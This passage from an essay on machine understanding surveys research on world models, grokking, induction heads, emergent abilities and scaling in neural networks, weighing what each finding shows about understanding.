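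It is also unclear whether the network derives the genus, because a separate program extracts the surface and another step counts the holes. Freeborn describes the extraction program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only the investigator's tool, the system fails the fourth condition.

The second example uses a handful of Brahe's observations of Mars. Freeborn built two models, each of which takes a date and predicts where Mars will appear in the sky. The direct model fits smooth curves through the recorded angles. It reproduces the observations and captures some real regularities, such as how long Mars takes to return to the same position relative to the Earth and Sun. But nothing in it corresponds to an orbit. The orbital model first computes where Mars and the Earth are in space, then converts those positions into angles. Its orbit for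 Mars has an eccentricity, a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle, of about 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days. The true figures are about 0.093 and 687 days.

These figures are accurate, but Freeborn had built most of the astronomy into the orbital model by hand. The built-in assumptions were that Mars moves on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, that a line from the Sun to Mars sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and that the Earth moves in a simplified way. Training only set a few numbers, including the orbit's eccentricity, period and orientation.

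Freeborn admits that the credit may belong to the whole arrangement and not to the learned part, and notes that Kepler didn't search through all possible curves either. But Kepler had to give up combinations of circles to reach the ellipse, while the model started with the ellipse. The comparison still shows that the choice of inputs, outputs and intermediate quantities can limit how much a network can understand.

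### The taxi network's map

Vafa's Manhattan network seemed to predict accurately without an adequate model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of the network: one trained on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered, and one on random walks. All three almost always chose a legal next turn.

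Legal turns are weak evidence that a network has a map. Vafa and colleagues explain why with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without keeping any record of the board.

They therefore tested whole continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, any legal way to continue one is also a legal way to continue the other. On a test of whether the networks allowed the same continuations for both routes, the random-walk version scored 50%, and the other two scored 10% and 5%. The team also forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they did this at 1% of turns, the shortest-route network's share of valid routes fell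 from 99% to 66%, and at 10% of turns it fell to 6%. The random-walk network produced valid routes much more reliably, though its share fell to 51% when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

The team reconstructed the strange map from the random-walk network. To test whether the network knew the real streets and only made occasional mistakes, they inserted random errors into valid routes at the same rate as the network's mistakes and reconstructed a map from those routes. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

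Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same network and found an accurate map. In 89% of cases, they could recover from its internal activity which intersection a legal move leads to. The network also used this map to choose turns. When they edited its activity so that it registered a different intersection, it usually chose the turn that was right for that intersection. Its mistakes came from losing track of its position. The patterns that stand for different intersections overlap, and late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the network can register a wrong one instead. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. These errors are not random, which may be why the check with random errors didn't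 detect them.

So the claim that this network has no coherent map was too strong. But Beckmann and colleagues found no such map in the other two versions, where the same method recovered the next intersection only 24% and 12% of the time. The random-walk version and one of these share an architecture, so the difference is probably due mostly to the training routes. In Freeborn's terms, the random-walk network has an adequate model but is unreliable at deriving answers from it, while the others lack the model.

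### Did the orbit network find Newton's law?

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the forces behind them, as Newton did. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around stars, and it predicted positions in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system. A network that already worked with something like force should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly.

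Vafa and colleagues also trained the network on force strengths from thousands of solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none made physical sense. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the correct law every time.

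The fault seems to lie partly in the encoding. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) points out that Vafa's team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network a separate symbol for each. The symbols didn't show which bins were neighbours. The network learned this only roughly from the data, and without accurate distances it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

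Liu and colleagues gave a similar network ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training to stop its errors from accumulating. When the network was given the last 100 positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it was given only the last two, the reverse was true. In Newtonian physics, two positions are enough to predict the next one, because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving.

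This was a simplified version of the task, and being able to read the quantity from the network doesn't show that the network uses it. Still, the result suggests that the earlier failure was not inevitable for networks of this kind. Restricting the network to two positions is a hint from physics, though a much weaker one than giving it an ellipse. The network given 100 positions also made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone may favour a Keplerian model over a Newtonian one.

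### Fractured understanding

Freeborn proposes the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis to explain why networks can seem both knowledgeable and ignorant. Under this hypothesis, networks often have real systematic understanding, but it is split into locally reliable pieces with few general principles connecting them. Freeborn lists several ways this happens. A network's internal quantities may not match the natural ones for the subject, as when the direct model of Mars has angles but no orbit. The network may rely on a cue that works only in the training data. It may also mix separate factors, or behave quite differently when a small change moves it from one piece to another.

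Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. Large networks are flexible enough to fit data with a patchwork. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it tends to find a patchwork before it finds a general rule. And once the patchwork predicts well, the loss provides little pressure to reorganise it. Freeborn accepts that some networks do find general rules, particularly when training also penalises complexity.

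In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues propose a related idea, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if a network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. Their main evidence is a pair of networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and gives its colour. Visitors to the website Picbreeder produced one network over many generations by choosing images they liked. Kumar's team trained the other in the usual way to copy the finished picture.

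The pictures look identical, but the networks are very different inside. In the Picbreeder network, the left-right symmetry of the skull appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, the symmetry appears only at the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an imposter. They think the order of learning matters, since the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. They don't claim that all networks trained in the usual way must be like this, and they think more varied data might make a network unify its concepts.

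Freeborn's hypothesis is about how well a network's model fits its target, and it predicts failures when the situation changes. Kumar's hypothesis, about how the network organises what it has learned, applies even if the network never makes a mistake. The trained skull network gives the right colour for every pixel, so no test of its outputs would reveal a problem. The problem should appear when the network has to learn something new, such as a skull with a different expression. Freeborn would probably also credit the network with some understanding of the skull, whereas Kumar and colleagues say it doesn't understand the regularities in the picture at all.

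It's uncertain how much the skull tells us about large networks, because each skull network draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 could do both, but they acknowledge that we can't tell from its answers whether it had one way of adding or had learned more separate ones. Outputs can also make a network look worse than it is. The taxi network's outputs suggested a broken map when its internal map was good.

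### Is this enough to call it understanding?

A pocket calculator meets Freeborn's four conditions for addition. Its circuits model addition, and its keys and display supply the bridge principles. Its rule is very short, and its answers are correct for any numbers that fit on the display, so by both measures it understands addition extremely well. Many people will think this refutes the account.

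Freeborn can reply that the account is deliberately thin. It is meant to give people who disagree about machines a common starting point, not to capture the ordinary meaning of "understanding" or say what is sufficient for scientific understanding. The claim about the calculator is only that it understands what two numbers add up to, not that it understands arithmetic or why people add. And if tacit skill counts as understanding when a person catches a ball, it seems arbitrary to exclude it in a machine just because the machine can't describe what it does.

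But a person who catches a ball can usually do much more, such as expect a heavier ball to hurt. Freeborn's account leaves out several things that other philosophers consider essential. It doesn't require a system to know what causes what, though Freeborn suggests adding this in a stronger version. It also doesn't require the ability to explain something in one's own words, which is central for Hills, or the commitment that Baumberger requires. Someone who thinks any of these is necessary for understanding will say that Freeborn has described only accurate modelling.

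I think the word "understands" is reasonable as long as the claim specifies which property is understood. "The orbital model understands the shape of Mars's orbit, given that it is an ellipse" is a modest claim that anyone can check. "The network understands planetary motion" suggests abilities that nobody has tested, and it would have been false of Vafa's orbit network. Specifying the property matters even more for language models, which Freeborn leaves for later work. One would have to ask separately whether such a model understands the language it was trained on and whether that gives it any understanding of the world the language describes.

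## Does understanding appear gradually or suddenly during training?

Researchers can follow a network's development by saving copies of its weights (checkpoints) during training and testing each one. Some abilities improve a little at every checkpoint. Others stay no better than guessing for most of training, then become nearly perfect within a short stretch. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one kind of late jump as a shift "from memorization to understanding". Researchers can best check that description on a kind of arithmetic, because they have worked out in detail what happens inside small networks that learn it.

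### A late jump in clock arithmetic

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because the count starts again after 12. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, gave small networks part of the table for an operation like this and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs contained no information about order, such as that 5 comes after 4.

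Their best-known result is for division modulo 97, which is like division on a clock with 97 hours. Trained on half the table of answers, the network got nearly all the training cases right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. They used the term "grokking" for this late change from memorising answers to performing well on unseen cases. It was typical when the network had barely enough data to find the rule. With more data, performance on training and unseen cases rose together. For one complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network never found the rule, even with 95% of the table.

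Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind chatbots, to add on a clock with 113 hours. The training data contained about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network learned to place each number on a circle and add by rotating.

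The 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For x = 270° and y = 150°, the first gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(60° − 30°c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is 2.

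The wrong answers 1 and 3 still score 0.87, and on a clock with 113 hours the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network widens this gap by using several circles, on which the numbers advance at different speeds. If the numbers advance 150° per hour on a second circle, the answer 2 scores 1 there as well, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both circles, the right answer has a total of 2 and no other answer has more than 1.

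Nanda's main network used five circles. Removing any of them from its output made its answers much worse, while removing everything else made them slightly better. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found grokking and the same identities in an image generator that did the sums with pictures. But according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers had found that changing the training settings could make a network add in a different way.

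### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they looked for it in the checkpoints using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five circles contribute to its answers. Excluded loss is its loss on the training data when everything except the five circles contributes.

By these measures, training had three phases. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the circles. In the second phase, circuit formation, which lasted until pass 9,400, accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved, but answers computed from the circles alone kept improving. The network also came to depend on the circles for pairs it had already memorised, since removing them now made its answers to those pairs worse. In the last phase, cleanup, the memorised answers disappeared from the network and its loss on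 unseen pairs suddenly fell.

Weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking every weight unless fitting the data counteracts it, caused the cleanup. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than the circles do, so once the circles could produce the answers, weight decay removed the stored ones. Until then, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the stored answers added noise that drowned out the circles. Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar. Power's division network grokked without any, so other features of training can have the same effect.

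In this case, accuracy jumped, but the mechanism behind it grew gradually. The rule had been forming for 8,000 passes by the time the old answers stopped interfering and accuracy rose.

A late jump on its own is also a poor sign of understanding. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced one in linear regression, which does little more than fit a line to data. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. A network that has memorised its data also does not always go on to generalise. *Too Big to Think* (2025) describes one that got about 98% of the sums it was trained on right, but none of the held-out sums, even after 1.5 million rounds of training.

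Even a network that has grokked understands something quite narrow. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers on a 97-hour clock has the same structure as adding on a 96-hour clock. When the numbers are represented by arbitrary symbols, a network cannot distinguish the two. Its answers are about one operation rather than the other only because of the researchers' key to the symbols, which Freeborn would call a bridge principle.

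### Why broad distinctions come first

Learning can be sudden even when no memorised answers hide the progress. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed this in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. Their network has two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds, so it is simple enough that they could find an exact mathematical solution for how it learns. It learns which properties go with which living things, for example that a canary can move and fly, a salmon can move and swim, an oak has bark and a rose has petals.

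These data contain a broad distinction between animals and plants, and finer ones between bird and fish and between tree and flower. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, separates the distinctions and gives each a strength s, which is larger the more of the data it accounts for. Let a be how much of a distinction the network has learned so far, starting near 0 and ending at s. Saxe's solution is equivalent to

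τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where t is training time and τ is a constant that sets the pace. For a network with one layer, the equation is

τ da/dt = s − a.

The extra a on the right of the first equation produces stages. The two layers multiply each other, so neither can learn much about a distinction until the other has learned something about it. Progress is very slow while a is small, then speeds up, then levels off as a approaches s.

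This takes roughly (τ/s) ln(s/ε), where ε is the starting value of a. If the animal–plant distinction has a strength of 4, the bird–fish distinction has a strength of 1, and ε is 0.001, the two-layer network learns the first in about 2.1τ and the second in about 6.9τ. The one-layer network takes 8.3τ and 6.9τ, so it learns them at nearly the same time rather than in stages. Both networks can end up giving identical answers, so the stages come entirely from how the two-layer network learns.

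Between stages, the network's answer to one question can get worse while its grasp of the whole subject improves. After it has learned to tell animals from plants, but before it can tell birds from fish, it increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, though nothing in its data supports this. It later unlearns the prediction. Saxe and colleagues compare this error with that of children who say that worms have bones.

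Real networks are far more complicated, and the theory also assumes that the weights start out very small. But it shows that learning in tiny steps can still happen in stages.

### Two sudden changes in language models

Language models change abruptly early in training, in a way that affects much of what they do. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this change to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that fetch information from earlier in the text. In an induction head, two of these work together. If the current token is "Durs", the pair finds the last place "Durs" appeared and makes the token that followed it there, "leys", a more likely prediction. The rule works for any two tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, so it is not a lookup table.

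Olsson's team measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing its loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. The gain was under 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) before the change and about 0.4 afterwards, when the model gave the correct 500th token roughly one and a half times the probability it gave the correct 50th. Nearly all of the increase happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, or perhaps the first 1–2% for a large model, and induction heads formed in the same window.

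Here the mechanism and the ability both appeared abruptly, and Olsson's team also had evidence that the mechanism caused the ability. Models with a single layer can't form induction heads, and they hardly improved. When the team changed the design so that a single layer could form them, those models improved too. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the gain. For large models the evidence is only correlational, in some cases across 15 checkpoints.

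As with Saxe's salmon, some predictions got worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, models were better at predicting "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter", because they predicted "Dursley" again. Copying earlier text is a useful rule for predicting text, but only a very small part of understanding a story.

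A later theoretical paper, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), found that in a simplified model, the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text, so doubling the length makes the wait about four times as long.

BERT, an early language model, learned grammar in two jumps. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found that some of its attention heads suddenly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, BERT became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Both changes happened during a steep drop in loss that lasted 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The jumps also appeared on continuous measures, so they weren't just a result of marking answers right or wrong, which can make gradual improvement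 look sudden both during training and across models of different sizes.

To test whether the links caused the ability, the team trained a version of BERT with a penalty for forming them. After 100,000 steps, this version chose the grammatical sentence 67% of the time, compared with 74% for ordinary BERT and 50% for guessing, and it showed neither jump clearly. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues conclude that the links are necessary for complex grammar. The scores support a weaker claim, because the penalised version still learned a good deal of grammar in some other way. A version rewarded for forming the links did no better than ordinary BERT on grammar and was worse at predicting words.

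### Abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. For example, a bilingual person who always speaks English at work may seem to know only English. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to a small image generator in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained it on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen.

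When asked for small blue circles, the generator at first drew something close to one of the familiar kinds. But well before ordinary requests worked, the researchers could make it draw small blue circles by directly changing its internal activity. They found that this hidden ability appeared suddenly, at a sharp turn in the path of its learning. In modular addition, the internal change was gradual and the visible change was abrupt, so neither pattern holds for every network.

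Probes can also find information in a network before it appears in the network's answers. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports that on all eight tasks tested, including addition and sorting, a probe could find the right answer at checkpoints where the model could not yet give it. But the probe may have computed part of the answer itself. Park's result is stronger evidence of an ability because the generator drew the circles itself, although only when the researchers steered it.

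Some of the delay comes from the last step of the computation, the readout, which turns internal activity into probabilities for the next token. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), researchers took Pythia-1B, an open language model, at training step 256 and gave it the readout from step 1,000. Its loss on Wikipedia text fell by 1.5 nats, which means it gave the right token about four and a half times the probability. At step 512, the same swap lowered the loss by only 0.15 nats. But the readout doesn't explain every delay. In a larger Pythia model, a probe could detect whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before any of the readouts the researchers tried could express it.

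### How large models acquire facts

It was unclear whether anything like grokking would happen in large language models, because they train on most of their text about once, whereas the arithmetic networks trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times.

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on biographies of invented people. They tested it on new sentences about each person, so that repeating a memorised sentence wouldn't help. The model first learned how common each birthplace or employer was. Then its performance stopped improving for a while, and this plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. Finally, it gradually learned the facts about individuals.

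While performance stood still during the plateau, the model was forming the attention patterns that connect a person's name to the facts stored about them. The researchers showed this by restarting training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, and the new model skipped it. As soon as the model knew facts about individuals, it also began to give overconfident answers about people it had never encountered, without recognizing that it had no facts about them to recall.

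Two studies of full-sized models used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish their checkpoints. *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested an OLMo model with 7 billion weights on 160 facts. The model reached 80% accuracy on facts about places after about 100 billion tokens, and on facts about people, such as who directed a film, after about 290 billion. Attention heads that helped with almost any sentence appeared before more specialised ones, which resembles Saxe's order of broad before fine. The heads that helped with single facts kept changing. Even at the last checkpoint before the final model, only about a fifth of them overlapped with the final model's, so a model can reorganise a lot while its accuracy stays steady.

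Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, which sends each piece of text through a selection of smaller networks called experts. They matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, and found that the model got the questions right some time after its loss on the texts had levelled off. The delay was longer for harder material, and there was no single moment when the model as a whole began to generalise. After the loss levelled off, the routes that related texts took through the experts became more alike.

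This is weaker evidence of grokking than it may seem. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which guarantees a jump in each group. Only the delay is informative, and they measured it with ten checkpoints. They also concentrated on texts the model had learned early, which leaves more room for a delay. They counted a text as memorised when the loss on it was low and stable, even if the model had not yet trained on it, and they acknowledge that earlier studies might have called that generalisation. The changing routes are better evidence that useful reorganisation continues after the loss levels off.

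### Is a jump in performance a jump in understanding?

| Case | Gradual | Abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Growth of the rotation circuit | Success on unseen pairs |
| Saxe's two-layer network | Each adjustment to the weights | Learning of each distinction |
| Induction heads | Overall loss, apart from a bump | The heads and the use of earlier text |
| Grammar in BERT | Later improvement in loss | Links between words, then grammatical ability |
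| Small image generator | Improvement before the sharp turn | The hidden ability |
| Invented biographies | Formation of recall circuits, then learning of facts | The end of the plateau |
| OLMo models | Reorganisation of heads and routes | Possibly, success on small groups of questions |

Whether a jump in performance counts as a jump in understanding depends partly on which account of understanding we use. If someone stopped training Nanda's network after 9,000 passes, Dr Decode, who looks for the right model inside, would find the rotation circuit almost complete and say the network already understands a good deal. Dr Benchmark would see it fail on unseen pairs and say it understands almost nothing. For Dr Benchmark, the later jump in accuracy is a jump in understanding.

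Freeborn's account of understanding requires both a model and the ability to derive answers from it. After 9,000 passes, the network has most of the model but can't reliably get new answers from it. The network also does worse on description length because it still stores thousands of answers along with the rule. On this account, its understanding is incomplete until the cleanup, even though much of what that understanding requires developed gradually. The survey's phrase "from memorization to understanding" is therefore defensible as a description of where the network starts and ends, but misleading if it suggests that the rule appeared at the jump.

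Induction heads leave less room for dispute, because the mechanism and the ability appeared together. Large language models are harder to judge, because their overall scores average over a huge number of separate abilities. If a model learned a thousand things suddenly, each at a different time, its average score would still rise smoothly. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence that the model's understanding of any one subject grew smoothly.

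## Does understanding grow smoothly as models get larger?

When developers build language models with more weights and train them on more text, the loss falls roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in size removes about the same fraction of the loss that can still be removed. Individual abilities don't always improve this smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Performance stays close to chance up to a certain scale and then rises well above chance.

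The typical evidence for sudden jumps compares models of the same family. GPT-3 came in several sizes, and versions with fewer than 13 billion weights got almost no three-digit additions and subtractions right. Performance jumped at 13 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion weights did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better. On Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 was at chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training task was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion weights, later beat chance. A small model's failure is therefore weak evidence about what larger models of the same kind can do.

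Some people also call an ability emergent if nobody deliberately trained the model for it. Millière and Buckner note that such abilities often look less surprising once someone examines the training data. For example, we might expect a model whose training data includes thousands of chess games to produce plausible moves.

### The metric objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If an answer takes ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

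| Accuracy per step | Average steps right out of ten | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

If three models of increasing size have these accuracies per step, the smallest seems to lack the ability and the largest seems to have it, although the largest gets only twice as many steps right. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because the smallest model, with a success rate of 0.001, will probably score zero on 100 questions.

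Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of fully correct answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict marking but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two ways of marking. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full credit if the model ranks the right option first and none otherwise.

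Wei's team had already noticed part of this. On six tasks, small models gave the right answers more probability as they got larger, even while their scores stayed close to guessing. The two sides accept much of the same data but disagree mainly about what it implies.

### What the objection leaves unexplained

Often an answer is useful only if every part of it is correct, as with the digits of a bank balance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, which a metric's mathematical form can't settle. If understanding addition means being able to add, the jump in accuracy from 0.001 to 0.90 is a large gain in understanding, whatever happened to the individual steps.

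Partial credit may also measure something other than partial understanding. For example, in 4,738 + 2,586 = 7,324, a model can get the first digit by estimating the total and the last by adding 8 and 6, so it can get two of the four digits right without knowing how to carry. If larger models estimate better, the partial score will rise smoothly even if none of them has learned to carry.

The arithmetic also doesn't explain why accuracy per step rises, or guarantee that it rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues say that some emergent abilities may be real. Some probably arise because a task requires a network of a minimum size. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a certain number of layers, much as ordinary induction heads need two. Changing the metric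 won't let a network with too few layers solve it.

### Thresholds in loss

Loss may predict a model's abilities better than size does. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did about equally well on twelve tests, whatever their size. A small model trained for a long time could therefore match a larger one trained briefly. This helps explain why LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion weights, could beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on MMLU.

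On eight of the tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and two sets of math word problems, one in English and one in Chinese), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss.

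Du and colleagues also responded to the metric objection. For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer's team had used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve because a model has become less confident, even if it hasn't learned any answers. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score did improve before the threshold, but it became better than 0.75 only after the threshold.

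Even so, they found that scores climbed gradually, rather than leaping, once the loss fell below 2.2. That threshold depends on the training text and on how the developers divide it into tokens, so it isn't a universal point at which understanding begins.

### Same size, different outcome

Most comparisons use one model of each size, because large models are expensive to train. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. They trained the networks on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that did well and a group that did badly, with few in between. The split remained when the team used a continuous measure based on loss.

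As the networks got larger, the proportion that succeeded mostly rose gradually. Suppose the chance of success at four sizes is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. If a lab trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes. The lab may then conclude that the ability begins at the third size, even though some smaller models could have learned it too. Depth also had a real minimum, since networks with one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were.

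The team's experiment with English grammar reveals more about understanding. Networks learned to turn sentences such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. All the practice questions fitted both the correct rule, which is to move the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong one, which is to move the first auxiliary in the sentence. On test sentences where the rules disagree, most six-layer networks scored 100%, but a few scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule. The six-layer networks were more systematic than the three-layer ones, which mostly scored around 70% because they followed neither rule consistently.

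Zhao and colleagues also tested a pretrained language model with 500 million weights. They randomised some of its final parts 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. The copies again split into two groups. One group scored nearly zero because it didn't answer in the required format. The other group used the format and scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing, so the split is little evidence of a difference in knowledge. Some of the jumps on MMLU may likewise come from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

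### How many jumps can make a smooth curve

Sudden gains that come at different points can average out to a smooth curve, across models of different sizes as well as during training. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a theory on this idea in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that models learn in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as facts or procedures, each of which a model either has or lacks. In their theory, models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and larger models learn more quanta.

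Let p_k be the share of predictions that need the k-th most useful quantum. The model assumes that

p_k ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. If each prediction needs one quantum, and every quantum reduces the loss on its own predictions by the same amount, then after the network has learned n of them, the loss that remains to be removed is roughly proportional to n^−α. This is a power law, like the one that researchers observe.

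If α is 1, for example, the first quantum helps with 61% of predictions, the tenth with 0.6% and the hundredth with 0.006%. A network that suddenly learns the hundredth goes from failure to success on the predictions that need it, but its average loss hardly changes. Learning the first ten quanta leaves 5.8% of the removable loss, and learning the first hundred leaves 0.6%.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task that works this way. It had 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each subtask was to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions of a string was odd or even. Networks learned each subtask abruptly once they reached a certain size or had a certain amount of data, while their average loss fell smoothly.

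The pattern is less clear in real language. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most tokens improved over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest this is because most predictions draw on many quanta. They may be right, but we would also expect gradual improvement if there were no quanta, so most of the curves can't confirm the theory.

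Later tests have had mixed results. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory can accurately predict how quickly loss falls as networks grow, but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives similar subtasks from a different theory, in which networks learn many of them gradually and in parallel. If that theory is right, the subtasks could exist without producing sudden abilities.

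In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn skills in a fixed order. They tested nine models, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, on 91 simple tasks during training. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. The models learned copying first and multistep arithmetic late. They usually learned combined tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after the parts.

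This suggests that larger models don't learn these skills wholly differently from smaller ones. But the metric objection applies here too. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get both right only 64% of the time. A combined task would therefore reach any fixed pass mark later, even if the model learned nothing extra to combine the steps. The similar order also disappeared when the team measured each task relative to the model's own best score.

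### Reasoning training and longer thinking

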